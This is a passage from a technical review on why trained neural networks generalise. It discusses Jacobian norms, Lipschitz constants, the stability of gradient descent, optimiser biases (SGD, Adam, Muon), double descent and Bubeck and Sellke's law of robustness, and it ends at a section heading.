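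Forouzesh and colleagues also compared VGG and ResNet networks with test accuracies of up to 87%. Test loss had a correlation of 0.414 with the Jacobian norm measured before the softmax and 0.116 with the norm measured after it, the opposite of what Novak and colleagues had reported. Forouzesh and colleagues attribute this to confident mistakes, which raise the loss but have a very low Jacobian norm after the softmax.

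Another difference is that Novak and colleagues predicted the gap in accuracy, whereas Forouzesh and colleagues predicted cross-entropy loss. Multiplying every score by ten makes the loss on confidently misclassified images about ten times larger and the measured sensitivity a hundred times larger. Sensitivity and loss can therefore rise together simply because the scores are larger, even if the number of mistakes stays the same.

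Forouzesh and colleagues recognised this problem and tested it on small networks trained on part of MNIST. Sensitivity had a correlation of −0.757 with the misclassification rate, so the more sensitive networks tended to make fewer mistakes. The researchers then applied temperature scaling, which divides a network's scores by a constant to bring its confidence into line with its accuracy. After scaling, the correlation with misclassification was close to zero, at 0.087, but the correlation with loss was still 0.841. The 0.97 on CIFAR-10 is therefore good evidence about loss but little evidence about accuracy.

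Another difficulty is that the measure averages over the class scores, so it captures only the shift that all the scores share, which has no effect on the probabilities. If one score rises by 1 and another falls by 1, the average stays the same, even though the prediction may flip. The measure probably predicts loss because the shared shift and the differences between scores both grow with the overall scale of the network's output.

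The same explanation fits their finding that sensitivity before training predicts test loss after it. The prediction worked when the initial weights came from a standard normal distribution, for which sensitivity is proportional to (H/2)^M in a fully connected network with M hidden layers of H neurons. With three hidden layers, widening each from 100 to 500 neurons raises sensitivity by a factor of 125. The usual initialisation schemes cancel this effect by shrinking the weights of wider layers, so networks of all widths start with the same sensitivity, and sensitivity can't be used to rank them.

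### Following one direction at a time

A measure based only on the predicted class does not depend on the softmax or the scale of the scores. *Neural Expansion* (2026) measures how far one can move from an image in a given direction before the prediction changes, using fully connected networks, convolutional networks and transformers. For each test image, it reports the share of training images in the predicted class that one can reach in a straight line without leaving that class. This coverage was above 80% on standard datasets and between 17% and 24% for networks trained on random labels.

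Coverage separates these two kinds of network, but it is less useful for single images, because misclassified test images also had high coverage.

The study also added a term to the training loss to change coverage directly. On MNIST, encouraging correct predictions on perturbed training images raised test accuracy from 87.4% to 89.0%, and encouraging confident mistakes on them lowered it to 75.2%. A convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST showed the same pattern. The study presents these results as evidence that coverage has a causal role. However, training a network to misclassify slightly altered images would probably harm its accuracy whatever the mechanism, and training it to classify them correctly is a form of data augmentation.

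How stability changed in different directions is more relevant to the Lipschitz constant. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the internal representation responded noticeably to only 10 to 15 of the 3,072 independent directions in which an image can change. In an MNIST network, the average distance to a change of class grew by about two thirds between the first and fiftieth passes through the data. The distance grew in the directions to which the network was least sensitive and shrank in the most sensitive ones. Average stability can therefore improve during training while stability in the worst direction, which determines the Lipschitz constant, declines.

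## Why the noise in gradient descent can keep input gradients small

In Novak and colleagues' experiments, networks trained on small batches were less sensitive to their inputs than networks trained on all the data at once. One possible cause is that training with large steps and small batches cannot settle where the output depends strongly on the weights. The first layer links that dependence to the input gradient, which is the input Jacobian when the network has a single output.

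### Two gradients with a common factor

*On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (Ma and Ying, 2021) starts from the fact that the first layer multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W₁. The rest of the network receives the input only through the product z = W₁x. Let g be the gradient of the output f with respect to z.

By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the input is W₁ᵀg. Its length is at most ‖W₁‖·‖g‖, where ‖W₁‖ is the spectral norm of the first layer. The derivative with respect to the weight connecting input j to neuron i is gᵢxⱼ, so the gradient with respect to all first-layer weights has length ‖g‖·‖x‖. Both expressions contain ‖g‖, and eliminating it gives

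‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ (‖W₁‖ / ‖x‖) · ‖∇_W₁ f‖

Squaring this and averaging over the training data gives

mean ‖∇ₓf‖² ≤ (‖W₁‖² / x_min²) · mean ‖∇_W f‖²

where x_min is the length of the shortest training input. The right-hand side now includes the gradients for all the weights, which can only make it larger. The left-hand side is the geometric complexity of a network with one output. If ‖W₁‖ = 2, x_min = 10 and the mean squared weight gradient is 50, the mean squared input gradient is at most (4/100) × 50 = 2.

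This bound is useless if a training input is close to zero. Including the first layer's biases helps. The gradient with respect to them is g, so x_min² becomes x_min² + 1.

### Large steps rule out sharp minima

The next step is to show that training limits the weight gradients. Suppose the loss is half the mean squared error. Its second derivatives form a matrix called the Hessian, which describes how the loss curves in each direction of weight space. Each training example contributes two terms to it. One is the product of the example's weight gradient with itself, and the other is proportional to the example's error. At a perfect fit the errors are zero, which leaves

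H = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇_W f(xᵢ) ∇_W f(xᵢ)ᵀ

The eigenvalues of H are the curvatures of the loss along its principal directions. Their sum is exactly the mean squared weight gradient.

The step size η limits how large these curvatures can be. In a direction with curvature λ, the slope of the loss is λ times the distance from the minimum, so each step multiplies that distance by 1 − ηλ. The distance shrinks only if λ is below 2/η. For η = 0.1, the limit is 20. A curvature of 15 multiplies the distance by −0.5, so training converges, but a curvature of 25 multiplies it by −1.5, so training moves away from the minimum.

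The network f(x) = vwx, with one input and two weights, illustrates the mechanism. Its derivatives with respect to v and w are wx and vx. If the mean squared input is 1, the sharpness at a perfect fit is v² + w², which is at least 2|vw|. A stable minimum therefore requires |vw| ≤ 1/η. The function's slope is vw, so gradient descent with η = 0.1 cannot converge to a line steeper than 10. If the data lie on a line with slope 20, training fails to converge. A larger network can fit the same data with many functions, and the limit excludes some of the steep ones.

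The argument has a gap for larger networks, because stability limits each eigenvalue of H separately, while the bound on the input gradient depends on their sum. H has at most n positive eigenvalues, one for each training example, so the sum could be as large as 2n/η. With 5,000 examples and η = 0.1, the sum could reach 100,000, which would raise the earlier bound from 2 to 4,000. The guarantee is strong only if a few eigenvalues make up most of the sum.

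### What small batches add

Full-batch gradient descent has the same limit of 2/η, so the argument so far does not involve noise. Noise matters when some examples are much more sensitive to a weight than others. Suppose the squared derivative of the output with respect to some weight is 0 for one of two training examples and 30 for the other. The average curvature is 15, so full-batch training with η = 0.1 converges. With batches of one example, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by either 1 or −2, and the squared distance grows by a factor of 2.5 per step on average. If both squared derivatives were 15, every step would multiply the distance by −0.5. Small batches therefore favour fits with similar sensitivity across examples.

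Ma and Ying's theorem makes this precise. They call a minimum stable to order k if the k-th moments of the weights' displacement from it stay bounded. The first moment is the average displacement, and the second describes its spread. The theorem covers perfect fits under squared loss and replaces the loss near the minimum with its quadratic approximation. If SGD with batch size B is stable to order k, then every weight wⱼ satisfies

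(1/n) Σᵢ (∂f(xᵢ)/∂wⱼ)^(2k) ≤ 2^k B^(k−1) / η^k

For k = 1 the limit is 2/η, which does not depend on the batch size. For k = 2 it is 4B/η², so smaller batches lower the limit. In the example with derivatives of 0 and 30, the left-hand side for k = 2 is 450 and the limit at batch size 1 is 400, so the theorem excludes that minimum. The even split gives 225, which is below the limit.

Combined with the first-layer inequality, the theorem limits the input gradients at the training points. As k grows, the largest gradient dominates the average, so the result approaches a bound on the maximum Jacobian norm over the training data. But higher-order stability is a stronger assumption, because rare runs of unfavourable batches count for more.

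To extend the bound to new inputs, Ma and Ying also assume that the weight gradients do not grow much when the weights change slightly. A small change of the input has the same effect on z as a small change of W₁, so the bound also holds in a neighbourhood of each training point. If nearly all test points fall in these neighbourhoods, the test error is bounded too. The bound on the test error shrinks to zero with more data if the data lie on surfaces with fewer than k dimensions.

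Ma and Ying trained a fully connected network on 5,000 Fashion-MNIST images, a convolutional network on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images and a residual network on 5,000 CIFAR-100 images. Networks with smaller weight gradients also had smaller input gradients, and both tended to be smaller after training with large steps or small batches. The paper shows this in scatter plots without correlation coefficients, and does not report how close the measured gradients came to the bound.

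The bound would also weaken if ‖W₁‖ grew. In a ReLU network, multiplying the first layer by ten and dividing the second by ten makes ‖W₁‖ ten times larger without changing the function. Gradient training doesn't drift towards such lopsided weights, because it approximately preserves the balance between neighbouring layers. In the fully connected network, ‖W₁‖ rose from 1.03 to 2.26 over the first 20,000 steps and had reached only 2.27 after 50,000.

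### An implicit penalty from finite steps

The stability argument applies near the end of training. *The Geometric Occam's Razor Implicit in Deep Learning* (Dherin, Munn and Barrett, 2021) describes an effect that acts earlier and does not require a perfect fit. This effect builds on implicit gradient regularisation, which Barrett and Dherin found and named.

Gradient descent moves in separate steps, so it differs slightly from the continuous downhill path it approximates. For the loss λw²/2, one step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηλ, while following the slope continuously for a time η multiplies it by e^(−ηλ). If ηλ = 0.2, these factors are 0.800 and 0.819. Adding the penalty (η/4)‖∇L‖² to the loss L changes the continuous factor to 0.803, much closer to that of the actual step. Gradient descent therefore behaves approximately as if it were minimising the loss plus a penalty on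 the steepness of the loss.

Small batches strengthen the penalty. Suppose two examples have loss gradients of 1 and −1 in some weight. Their average is zero, so the penalty is zero in full-batch training. With batches of one, the squared gradient is 1 at every step and the penalty is η/4. More generally, the part of the penalty that comes from individual examples is proportional to η/B.

For a network with one output, an example's loss gradient is its error times the weight gradient of the output, so the penalty contains squared weight gradients, each multiplied by a squared error. The penalty is therefore strongest early in training, when errors are large, and zero at a perfect fit. The penalty also contains products of gradients from different examples and different classes. Dherin and colleagues note that the argument works only if these products are small or positive.

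The last step is to get from weight gradients to input gradients. Dherin and colleagues apply the first-layer argument to every layer, since a slight change of the input has the same effect on the output as some slight change of any one layer's weights. For a network with one output and l layers, the result is

‖∇ₓf‖² ≤ ‖∇_W f‖² / (T₁² + … + T_l²)

The first layer contributes T₁² = (1 + ‖x‖²)/‖W₁‖². With the numbers from the earlier example, this is about 25, which again gives a bound of about 2. If a second layer contributed another 25, the bound would fall to 1. Extra layers can therefore tighten the bound, but each term shrinks as the spectral norms grow during training.

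### Tests on image classifiers

Dherin and colleagues tested the prediction by training ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with SGD. They varied the step size from 0.005 to 0.2 at a batch size of 512, and the batch size from 8 to 1,024 at a step size of 0.2, with three random starts for each setting. All the networks reached a training loss of zero. Larger steps and smaller batches consistently gave lower geometric complexity and higher test accuracy.

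The step-size result is more convincing than the batch-size result. After a perfect fit, larger steps should make the class scores grow faster and so raise geometric complexity, but geometric complexity fell. In the batch-size comparison, every run took 100,000 steps, so networks trained with batches of 8 saw each training image 16 times, while those trained with batches of 1,024 saw it about 2,000 times. The difference in geometric complexity could come partly from this difference in exposure and not only from the noise.

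The same pattern appeared in fully connected networks on MNIST and in networks trained with momentum, which adds part of the previous step to the next one. It also appeared, less clearly, when training included mirrored images, a penalty on large weights and a falling step size.

There is some evidence that the penalty matters more than the randomness. Dherin and colleagues report that Geiping and colleagues matched the test accuracy of small-batch training when they trained networks on the full batch and added an explicit penalty similar to the implicit one.

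Dherin and colleagues found that explicit regularisers also lowered geometric complexity, whether they penalised the size of the weights, the layers' spectral norms or the steepness of the loss. More surprisingly, mislabelling up to 25% of the training images also lowered it, although fitting wrong labels needs a steeper function. This is probably because the researchers measured each network at its highest test accuracy, before it had memorised the wrong labels.

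### Confident classifiers escape the limit

Both arguments weaken under cross-entropy. The implicit penalty multiplies each squared weight gradient by the square of the error, which is now the difference between the predicted probability and the label. When the probability of the correct class rises from 0.5 to 0.999, the squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.000001.

The stability limit also weakens when the network is confident. With two classes, an example's main contribution to the curvature is its squared weight gradient times p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. The same factor shrinks the softmax Jacobian. If p is 0.999 for every example, a curvature limit of 20 allows squared weight gradients of around 20,000 in a single direction. Dividing by the margin does not restore the limit, because p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially as the margin grows.

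Stability at a perfect fit therefore does not explain the pattern in Dherin and colleagues' classifiers. Their results are consistent with an effect from early in training, before the networks became confident, but the final measurements cannot show when the effect arose.

### Stable minima can bend sharply at the edge of the data

Stability also restricts the shape of the function between training points. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, credit Mulayoff and colleagues (2021) with the first such result, for two-layer ReLU networks that have one input and fit the training data perfectly. Nacson and colleagues (2023) extended it to several inputs. Qiao and colleagues (2024) removed the need for a perfect fit, but only for one input. Liang and colleagues' theorem covers several inputs without requiring a perfect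 fit.

Each neuron in a two-layer ReLU network adds a kink to the function, where the slope changes. The theorem bounds a weighted sum of these slope changes, in which each weight depends on how much of the training data lies beyond the kink. At a stable perfect fit, the sum is at most 1/η − 1/2, where η is the step size. This bound is 9.5 for η = 0.1 and 0.5 for η = 1. At η = 2 it is zero, so the function can have no kinks among the data.

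Like the area that Gamba and colleagues measured, this total measures bending, not slope. It also gives little weight to kinks near the edge of the data. If the inputs are spread evenly over a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, a kink at distance t from the centre has a weight of roughly (1 − t)^(d+2). At t = 0.9, this is 0.001 in one dimension and 10⁻¹² in ten. A neuron that is active only near the edge can therefore be extremely steep without making the minimum unstable.

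A high-dimensional ball has room for very many such neurons, each active in its own small region. Liang and colleagues prove that the worst generalisation gap among stable minima therefore shrinks no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)), where n is the number of examples and d is the number of input dimensions. With ten input dimensions, halving this gap takes at least about 45 times as much data. For networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the corresponding rate is about n^(−1/4), so about 16 times as much data is enough whatever the input dimension.

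Gradient descent did find solutions of this kind in their experiments. They trained a network with 2,048 neurons on 512 noisy examples of a linear function of ten inputs. With a step size of 0.9, the sharpness hovered around the limit of 2.2, and each neuron was active on at most 10% of the examples but kept large weights. The mean squared error was about 1.105. With weight decay and a step size of 0.01, all neurons stayed active and the error was about 0.055. These figures are probably errors against the noise-free function, although one passage calls them training errors. The labels had a noise variance of 1, so a training error of 0.055 would indicate overfitting.

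The noise of small batches might prevent some of this. Liang and colleagues studied full-batch training, in which a neuron that is active on one example in a thousand adds little to the average curvature. Suppose the squared derivative for that one example is 10,000 and η = 0.1. The average is then 10, below the limit of 20, so full-batch training is stable. But Ma and Ying's condition for k = 2 rules out this minimum for any batch smaller than 250. It is not yet known whether small batches prevent the effect in practice. The rates for Liang and colleagues' setting also may not apply to photographs, which are far from evenly spread over a ball.

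### Adam and Muon

The arguments so far concern plain gradient descent and SGD, but developers train most large language models with other optimisers. Adam divides each weight's step by a running measure of the size of that weight's recent gradients, so all weights move at similar speeds. Muon, a newer method used to train DeepSeek-V4, treats each layer's update as a matrix and sets all its non-zero stretching factors to roughly 1.

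For Adam, the stability limit applies to the curvature after this rescaling, so Adam can reach regions where the raw curvature is higher. The limit may not apply to Muon. In *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026) trained a small tanh network on a subset of CIFAR-10 using full batches. Muon's rescaled curvature rose above the value at which training should have become unstable, but the loss did not diverge. They suspect this is because Muon's updates are poorly aligned with the directions of highest curvature. The argument linking step size to small weight gradients depends on a stability limit, so it can't be applied to Muon until one is known.

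Which optimiser finds the flattest minimum also depends on the training schedule. In a second experiment, Čović and colleagues used a measure of sharpness that corrects for the scale of the weights. With a constant step size, average sharpness was 0.82 for Muon, 1.93 for Adam and 2.06 for SGD. With a step size that fell during training, the order reversed, and the averages were 0.71 for Muon, 0.56 for Adam and 0.32 for SGD. They did not measure input gradients, but Dherin and colleagues measured geometric complexity under Adam. They found that it still fell with larger steps for most of training, but that batch size had no clear effect.

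Under cross-entropy, the optimisers also favour different solutions after fitting the data. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, study the problem of giving every training example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest possible weights. They proved that if the relative sizes of the weights settle down, the weights approach a candidate solution to this problem, where the measure of size depends on the optimiser. The measure is the sum of squared weights for gradient descent with momentum, the largest single weight for Adam, and the largest spectral norm of any layer for Muon.

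Muon's version is most directly connected to the Lipschitz constant, because it limits every factor of the spectral-norm product. Muon should therefore favour a low constant relative to the margin. But the theorem assumes a suitably shrinking step size and smooth activations, which excludes ReLU. A candidate solution also need not be the best one.

Experiments on the shape of decision boundaries seem to suggest that SGD favours simplicity more strongly than Adam does. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, trained two-layer ReLU networks to separate one cluster of points on the left from two clusters on the right, one above the other. Gradient descent learned a straight boundary that depended only on the horizontal coordinate, while Adam learned a bent one that was closer to optimal. They proved a version of this result for a simplified Adam that doesn't use past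 gradients.

A straight boundary does not imply a lower Lipschitz constant. Vasudeva and colleagues compare the classifiers x₁ and 3x₁ + |x₂|, which have Lipschitz constants of 1 and √10 (about 3.2). In one of their simulations, the cluster centres are at (−0.375, 0), (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3). The smallest margin at a centre, measured as the output's distance from zero, is 0.225 for the straight classifier and 0.975 for the bent one. Dividing the Lipschitz constant by this margin gives 4.4 for the straight classifier and 3.2 for the bent one. By this measure, the bent classifier, which resembles Adam's solution, is less sensitive.

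Vasudeva and colleagues also trained networks on MNIST digits with a coloured patch in the corner that indicated the class. When they swapped the colours at test time, the network trained with SGD classified 66.6% of images correctly and the one trained with Adam 86%. The SGD network agreed with a linear classifier on 95.5% of images, compared with 84% for the Adam network.

SGD can do better than Muon when a misleading shortcut is weak. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) added a single bright pixel to each MNIST digit, whose position revealed the label, and measured the best accuracy each optimiser reached on digits without the pixel. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, and Muon did better when it was bright. They explain that SGD learns the strongest feature first, while Muon learns all features at once. A faint pixel is weaker than the digit's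 shape, so SGD relies on the shape for longer.

Learning everything at once can also prevent a network from finding a common rule. Dragutinović and colleagues built a linear network with seven input channels, seven output channels and one shared hidden layer. The task was the same for every pair of channels, but training covered only 14 of the 49 pairs. After training with SGD, the network also solved the unseen pairs. A simplified version of Muon fitted the 14 pairs equally well but failed on the others. The SGD solution was simpler, with a hidden layer of rank about 4, while the Muon solution had a much higher effective rank. However, rank does not determine the Lipschitz constant, since a matrix of rank 4 can stretch its input as much as one of rank 64.

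## How the Lipschitz constant changes during training and with network width

The stability arguments limit the input gradients of a trained network, but they do not describe how those gradients change during training. Khromov and Singh tracked the Lipschitz constant throughout training by computing a lower bound, the largest Jacobian norm over the training points, and an upper bound, the product of the layers' spectral norms.

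### How tight the bracket is

When a network has only two inputs, the bounds on its Lipschitz constant can be checked by brute force. Khromov and Singh drew 45 points from three overlapping clusters and trained a small ReLU network until it classified all of them correctly. The lower bound was 135.8 and the upper bound was 389.1. They then computed the Jacobian norm at a million points covering a square around the data. The largest value was 144.2, and doubling the width of the square did not change it. The lower bound, which came from the training points, was therefore only about 6% below the constant. The function was steepest near the decision boundary, and some training points lay close to that boundary.

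The two bounds are almost useless for ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, because they were about 40 orders of magnitude apart after training on ImageNet. The upper bound was already around 10²⁷ before training, because the product grows exponentially with depth.

Several checks suggest that the true Lipschitz constant is much closer to the lower bound than to the upper one. Khromov and Singh took the 1,000 ImageNet images at which a ResNet-18 had the highest Jacobian norms and averaged them in pairs. The norms at the averaged images exceeded those at ordinary images by less than a factor of two. For a small network, they added test examples and a million mixtures of examples to the training points, and the maximum Jacobian norm was still much closer to the lower bound than to the upper one.

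These checks make it likely that the lower bound is close to the steepest slope near the data, but they can't rule out much steeper regions elsewhere. A million points cover a square densely, but no feasible sample covers the 150,528-dimensional space of ImageNet inputs.

### The constant rises during training

The main experiment on training used ReLU networks with one hidden layer and MNIST1D, a set of 4,000 short signals in ten classes. In networks with 256 hidden neurons, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant grew 63-fold and the upper bound grew 66-fold. In networks with 65,536 hidden neurons, the lower bound grew 40-fold and the upper bound grew 10-fold. The two bounds had similar values at initialisation, so growth this large means the true constant rose too.

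In one run at width 256, the largest Jacobian norm was 0.37 before training, 1.3 after 1,000 passes through the data, 9.9 after 10,000 and 19.4 after 50,000. Late in training, the norm grew roughly as the square root of training time. ResNet-50 showed a similar rate of growth over its last 30 passes.

Growing confidence under cross-entropy probably explains part of the rise, but the constant also rose under squared loss, which gives the outputs fixed targets. The lower bound on the final constant also grew about fourfold when Khromov and Singh increased the training set from 100 to 4,000 examples.

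The Lipschitz constant before training was a poor predictor of its value afterwards. Among networks with two to five hidden layers, the deeper ones had lower Jacobian norms before training but higher norms afterwards. Khromov and Singh also found that Adam produced a much higher constant than SGD, even when they compared each network at the end of its own training.

Khromov and Singh also argue theoretically that the Lipschitz constant grows at most in proportion to the number of training steps, but their derivation does not quite establish this. It limits how far apart the outputs for any two inputs can be, and a function whose outputs stay close together can still be steep. For example, the outputs of sin(5x) never differ by more than 2, but its slope reaches 5.

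In Khromov and Singh's experiments, training raised the Lipschitz constant from its value at random initialisation rather than lowering it. The final constant could still be low compared with those of other functions that fit the same data. The experiments also do not show whether the optimiser or the architecture determines the final constant, because all the networks were trained with gradient methods.

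### How much smoother could the fit have been?

One of Khromov and Singh's side experiments is relevant to the comparison with other fits. For every pair of training points, they divided the difference between the network's outputs by the distance between the inputs. They tested whether the largest ratio gave a better lower bound on the Lipschitz constant than the Jacobian did, and it did not.

By Kirszbraun's extension theorem, the ratio equals the smallest Lipschitz constant that any function with the same outputs at the training points can have. In the run at width 256, the ratio was 8.8 after 50,000 passes, while the largest Jacobian norm was 19.4. The network's Lipschitz constant was therefore at least 2.2 times this minimum. Between 1,000 and 10,000 passes, this factor was only about 1.4 to 1.6.

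Gradient training did not minimise the Lipschitz constant here, and the constant moved further from the minimum late in training. Still, a factor of 2.2 is small, given that functions with the same outputs on the data can be arbitrarily steep. This is some evidence that training finds a comparatively smooth fit, but it comes from a single run of a small network and assumes that the largest Jacobian norm is close to the true Lipschitz constant.

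### A peak near the interpolation threshold

The interpolation threshold is the smallest model size at which a network fits its training data perfectly. As model size increases, test error often falls at first, rises as the model approaches this threshold, and falls again beyond it. This pattern is called double descent.

Khromov and Singh found that the Lipschitz constant follows a similar curve. They trained convolutional networks of 16 widths on CIFAR-100, with its classes merged into 20 groups. The largest Jacobian norm, the average Jacobian norm and the spectral-norm product all peaked near the threshold and then fell in wider networks, as did the test loss. The pattern also appeared on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and in fully connected networks and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

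For CIFAR-10, they report the largest Jacobian norm over the training images for one run at each of six widths:

| Channels in first layer | Weights | Largest Jacobian norm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9,985 | 148 |
| 7 | 19,271 | 634 |
| 10 | 38,870 | 756 |
| 20 | 153,340 | 172 |
| 30 | 343,410 | 124 |
| 40 | 609,080 | 106 |

As a rule of thumb, the threshold is one weight per training image, which is 50,000 weights here. The network with 10 channels has close to that many, and its Jacobian norm is seven times that of the network with 40 channels.

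Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, independently found the same peak using a different measure. They took the root mean square of the Jacobian's spectral norm over the training points, which, unlike Khromov and Singh's lower bound, is an average over the data. They trained convolutional networks and ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 with up to 20% of the labels randomised, convolutional networks on CIFAR-100 with the original labels, and vision transformers on CIFAR-10. Their measure peaked near the interpolation threshold in every case. For the convolutional and residual networks, they also computed the spectral-norm product, which peaked there too.

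Differences in training time could explain part of the peak in Khromov and Singh's results. They trained each network until its loss gradient was small, up to a maximum number of passes, and networks near the threshold fit their data slowly. The Lipschitz constant rises during training, so longer runs would raise it in these networks. But Gamba and colleagues still found a peak when they trained all networks of the same type for the same number of passes, so training time cannot be the whole explanation.

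Their measurements during training show how the peak forms. Networks well below the threshold stopped improving early, and their Jacobian norms levelled off. Networks near the threshold kept reducing their training error slowly, and their Jacobian norms kept rising. Large networks fitted the data quickly, and their Jacobian norms then rose only slowly. At every size, the early rise in the Jacobian norm coincided with a rapid fall in test error, so a rising Lipschitz constant is not in itself a sign of overfitting.

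Smaller class scores do not explain why the Jacobian norm falls beyond the threshold, because larger networks were more confident about their training images, which alone would have made their scores steeper. The norm also peaked at the threshold on test images and on random noise, so the larger networks were flatter away from the points they had memorised as well.

In one partial exception, the spectral-norm product of Khromov and Singh's fully connected networks on MNIST1D started to rise again at very large widths. The test loss rose again with it.

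### Why test error and the constant move together

Khromov and Singh explain part of the connection by comparing networks that differ only in their random starting weights. Under squared loss, the average test error is the sum of a bias, which is the error of the networks' average prediction, and a variance, which measures how much individual networks differ from that average. In their experiment on MNIST1D, the bias barely changed with width, and the variance accounted for nearly all of the peak in test error.

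A low Lipschitz constant limits this variance. If several networks give similar outputs for one reference input and none of them is steep, they can't disagree much about other inputs. With the zero vector as the reference, the bound is

variance ≤ 3(C̄² + C²) · mean ‖x‖² + 3 · (variance at x = 0)

where C is the typical constant of one network and C̄ is the constant of the networks' average function. The bound rose and fell with the measured variance but was far above it. It also works in only one direction. Networks with low constants must roughly agree if they agree at zero, but networks with high constants need not disagree.

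### Wrong labels

Khromov and Singh tested how label noise affects the Lipschitz constant by training convolutional networks of 15 widths on CIFAR-10 with between 0% and 100% of the labels shuffled. At every noise level, the largest Jacobian norm peaked at some width, and more noise moved the peak to wider networks.

At a fixed width, the norm first rose with label noise and then fell. A network must become steeper to fit more shuffled labels, but once it can no longer fit them, its predictions become smoother. If the inputs are useless for predicting labels of +1 and −1, a network that cannot memorise the labels does best by always outputting 0, which gives it a Lipschitz constant of zero. A low constant can therefore mean that a network has failed to fit its data.

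Very wide networks fitted random labels with smoother functions than narrower networks did. This comparison is more informative than the usual one between true and random labels because only the width differs.

*Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (Gamba, Englesson and colleagues, 2022) measured how steeply the loss, rather than the class scores, changes with the input, separately for correctly and wrongly labelled training images. This slope is proportional to the prediction error, so it is close to zero at confidently fitted training images even if the scores change steeply there. The study therefore also measured the slope along paths of slightly altered images around each training image. The slope along these paths peaked at the interpolation threshold too, and the peak was higher around wrongly labelled images.

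The large networks confidently predicted the wrong label throughout the neighbourhood of a mislabelled image, rather than fitting that label with a narrow spike and staying correct everywhere else. Smoothness made their predictions worse near mislabelled images.

Two further experiments showed that a smoother fit does not always come with better test accuracy. In one, the researchers gave wrong labels to 80% of the training images in 20 of CIFAR-100's 100 classes. Wider networks again fitted the training data more smoothly, but the second fall in test error appeared only in the other 80 classes. In the other experiment, all the CIFAR-10 labels were random. The loss around the training images still became flatter beyond the threshold, while test accuracy stayed near chance. Greater width seems to make the fit smoother whether or not the labels are correct.

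### Why a smooth fit needs many parameters

A theorem explains why small models cannot fit noisy data smoothly. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider n training examples with d input dimensions and a model with p parameters. The labels contain noise of variance σ². If the model's mean squared training error is below σ² by some amount ε, it has fitted part of the noise. With high probability, its Lipschitz constant L then satisfies

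L ≥ (ε/σ) · √(nd/p)

up to constants and logarithmic factors.

The theorem relies on isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions that makes a function with a low Lipschitz constant take nearly the same value for almost all inputs. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. The function f(x) = x₁ has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its typical size is only 1/√3072, or about 0.018, because the squares of the 3,072 coordinates must sum to 1. A function that depends on x₁ alone would need a Lipschitz constant of about 55 to regularly reach values near +1 and −1.

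The probability that f(x) differs from its mean by at least t is at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), where d is the input dimension, L is the Lipschitz constant of f, and c depends on the distribution. With d = 3,072, c = 1 and L = 1, a deviation of at least 0.1 has a probability of less than one in two million. With L = 10, the bound for the same deviation exceeds 1 and is therefore uninformative.

The proof works by counting functions. Suppose the labels are random values of +1 and −1, and choose a function f with Lipschitz constant L before seeing the data. Since f is nearly constant, it takes at least one of these values with probability at most about exp(−d/L²). Roughly half of the n labels have that value, so f fits the whole training set with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants in the exponent.

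With N functions to choose from, the chance that at least one fits is at most N times the chance for a single function. A fit is therefore likely only if ln N is at least about nd/L². A model with p parameters can compute infinitely many functions, but slightly different parameters give almost the same function, so a finite grid of parameter settings can stand in for all of them. For this grid, ln N is roughly p, so p must be at least about nd/L², and L must be at least about √(nd/p).

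For 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, nd is 153.6 million. Ignoring constant factors and ε/σ, the minimum Lipschitz constant for a model with 10 million parameters is √15.36, or about 3.9. With 50,000 parameters, one per image, it is about 55. It falls to 1 only at about 154 million parameters. These values assume inputs of length about 1, so they are not comparable with the Jacobian norms in the table above.

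The noise condition is essential because without noise, the true function might be smooth and have few parameters, and a small model could fit the data exactly. Stopping training before the model fits the noise can also avoid the trade-off. But compressing a large network into a small one does not avoid it. Bubeck and Sellke show that if only s of the p weights are non-zero, s replaces p in the formula, apart from a logarithmic factor.

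### What the theorem leaves to training

The theorem implies that a smooth fit requires a large model, but not that training a large model produces a smooth fit. Large models can also fit the same data with extremely steep functions, and the proof does not involve gradient descent.

Bubeck and Sellke show that smooth fits exist with about as many parameters as the theorem requires. On a high-dimensional sphere, random training points are almost always at least a distance of 1 apart. One can place a gentle bump at each point, with a height equal to that point's label, and add the bumps up. The resulting function fits any labels, needs n(d + 1) parameters and has a Lipschitz constant that does not grow with n or d. However, it is useless for prediction because a typical new input lies outside all the bumps, where the function returns 0.

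The theorem also does not fully explain the peak in average Jacobian norms that both experimental studies found. It concerns only the steepest slope, and Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data while its average squared gradient is exponentially small.

The largest norms do not follow the formula closely either. In Khromov and Singh's table, each doubling of the channels, from 10 to 20 and from 20 to 40, roughly quadruples the number of weights, which would halve the theorem's minimum. The measured norm fell by factors of 4.4 and 1.6. The theorem gives only a lower limit, so these results do not contradict it, but something else must determine how far above that limit a trained network ends up.

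Bubeck and Sellke also applied the formula to real datasets, an exercise they call highly speculative. Images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels, so d should be an effective dimension. For MNIST, they take d to be between 15 and 150, which implies that a robust model needs roughly 1 to 10 million parameters. In an earlier experiment on MNIST, accuracy on deliberately perturbed images jumped from 10% to 90% at about 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. For ImageNet, they estimated that robust models would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, at a time when networks trained for robustness on it had at most about a billion.

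### The same trade-off for classifiers

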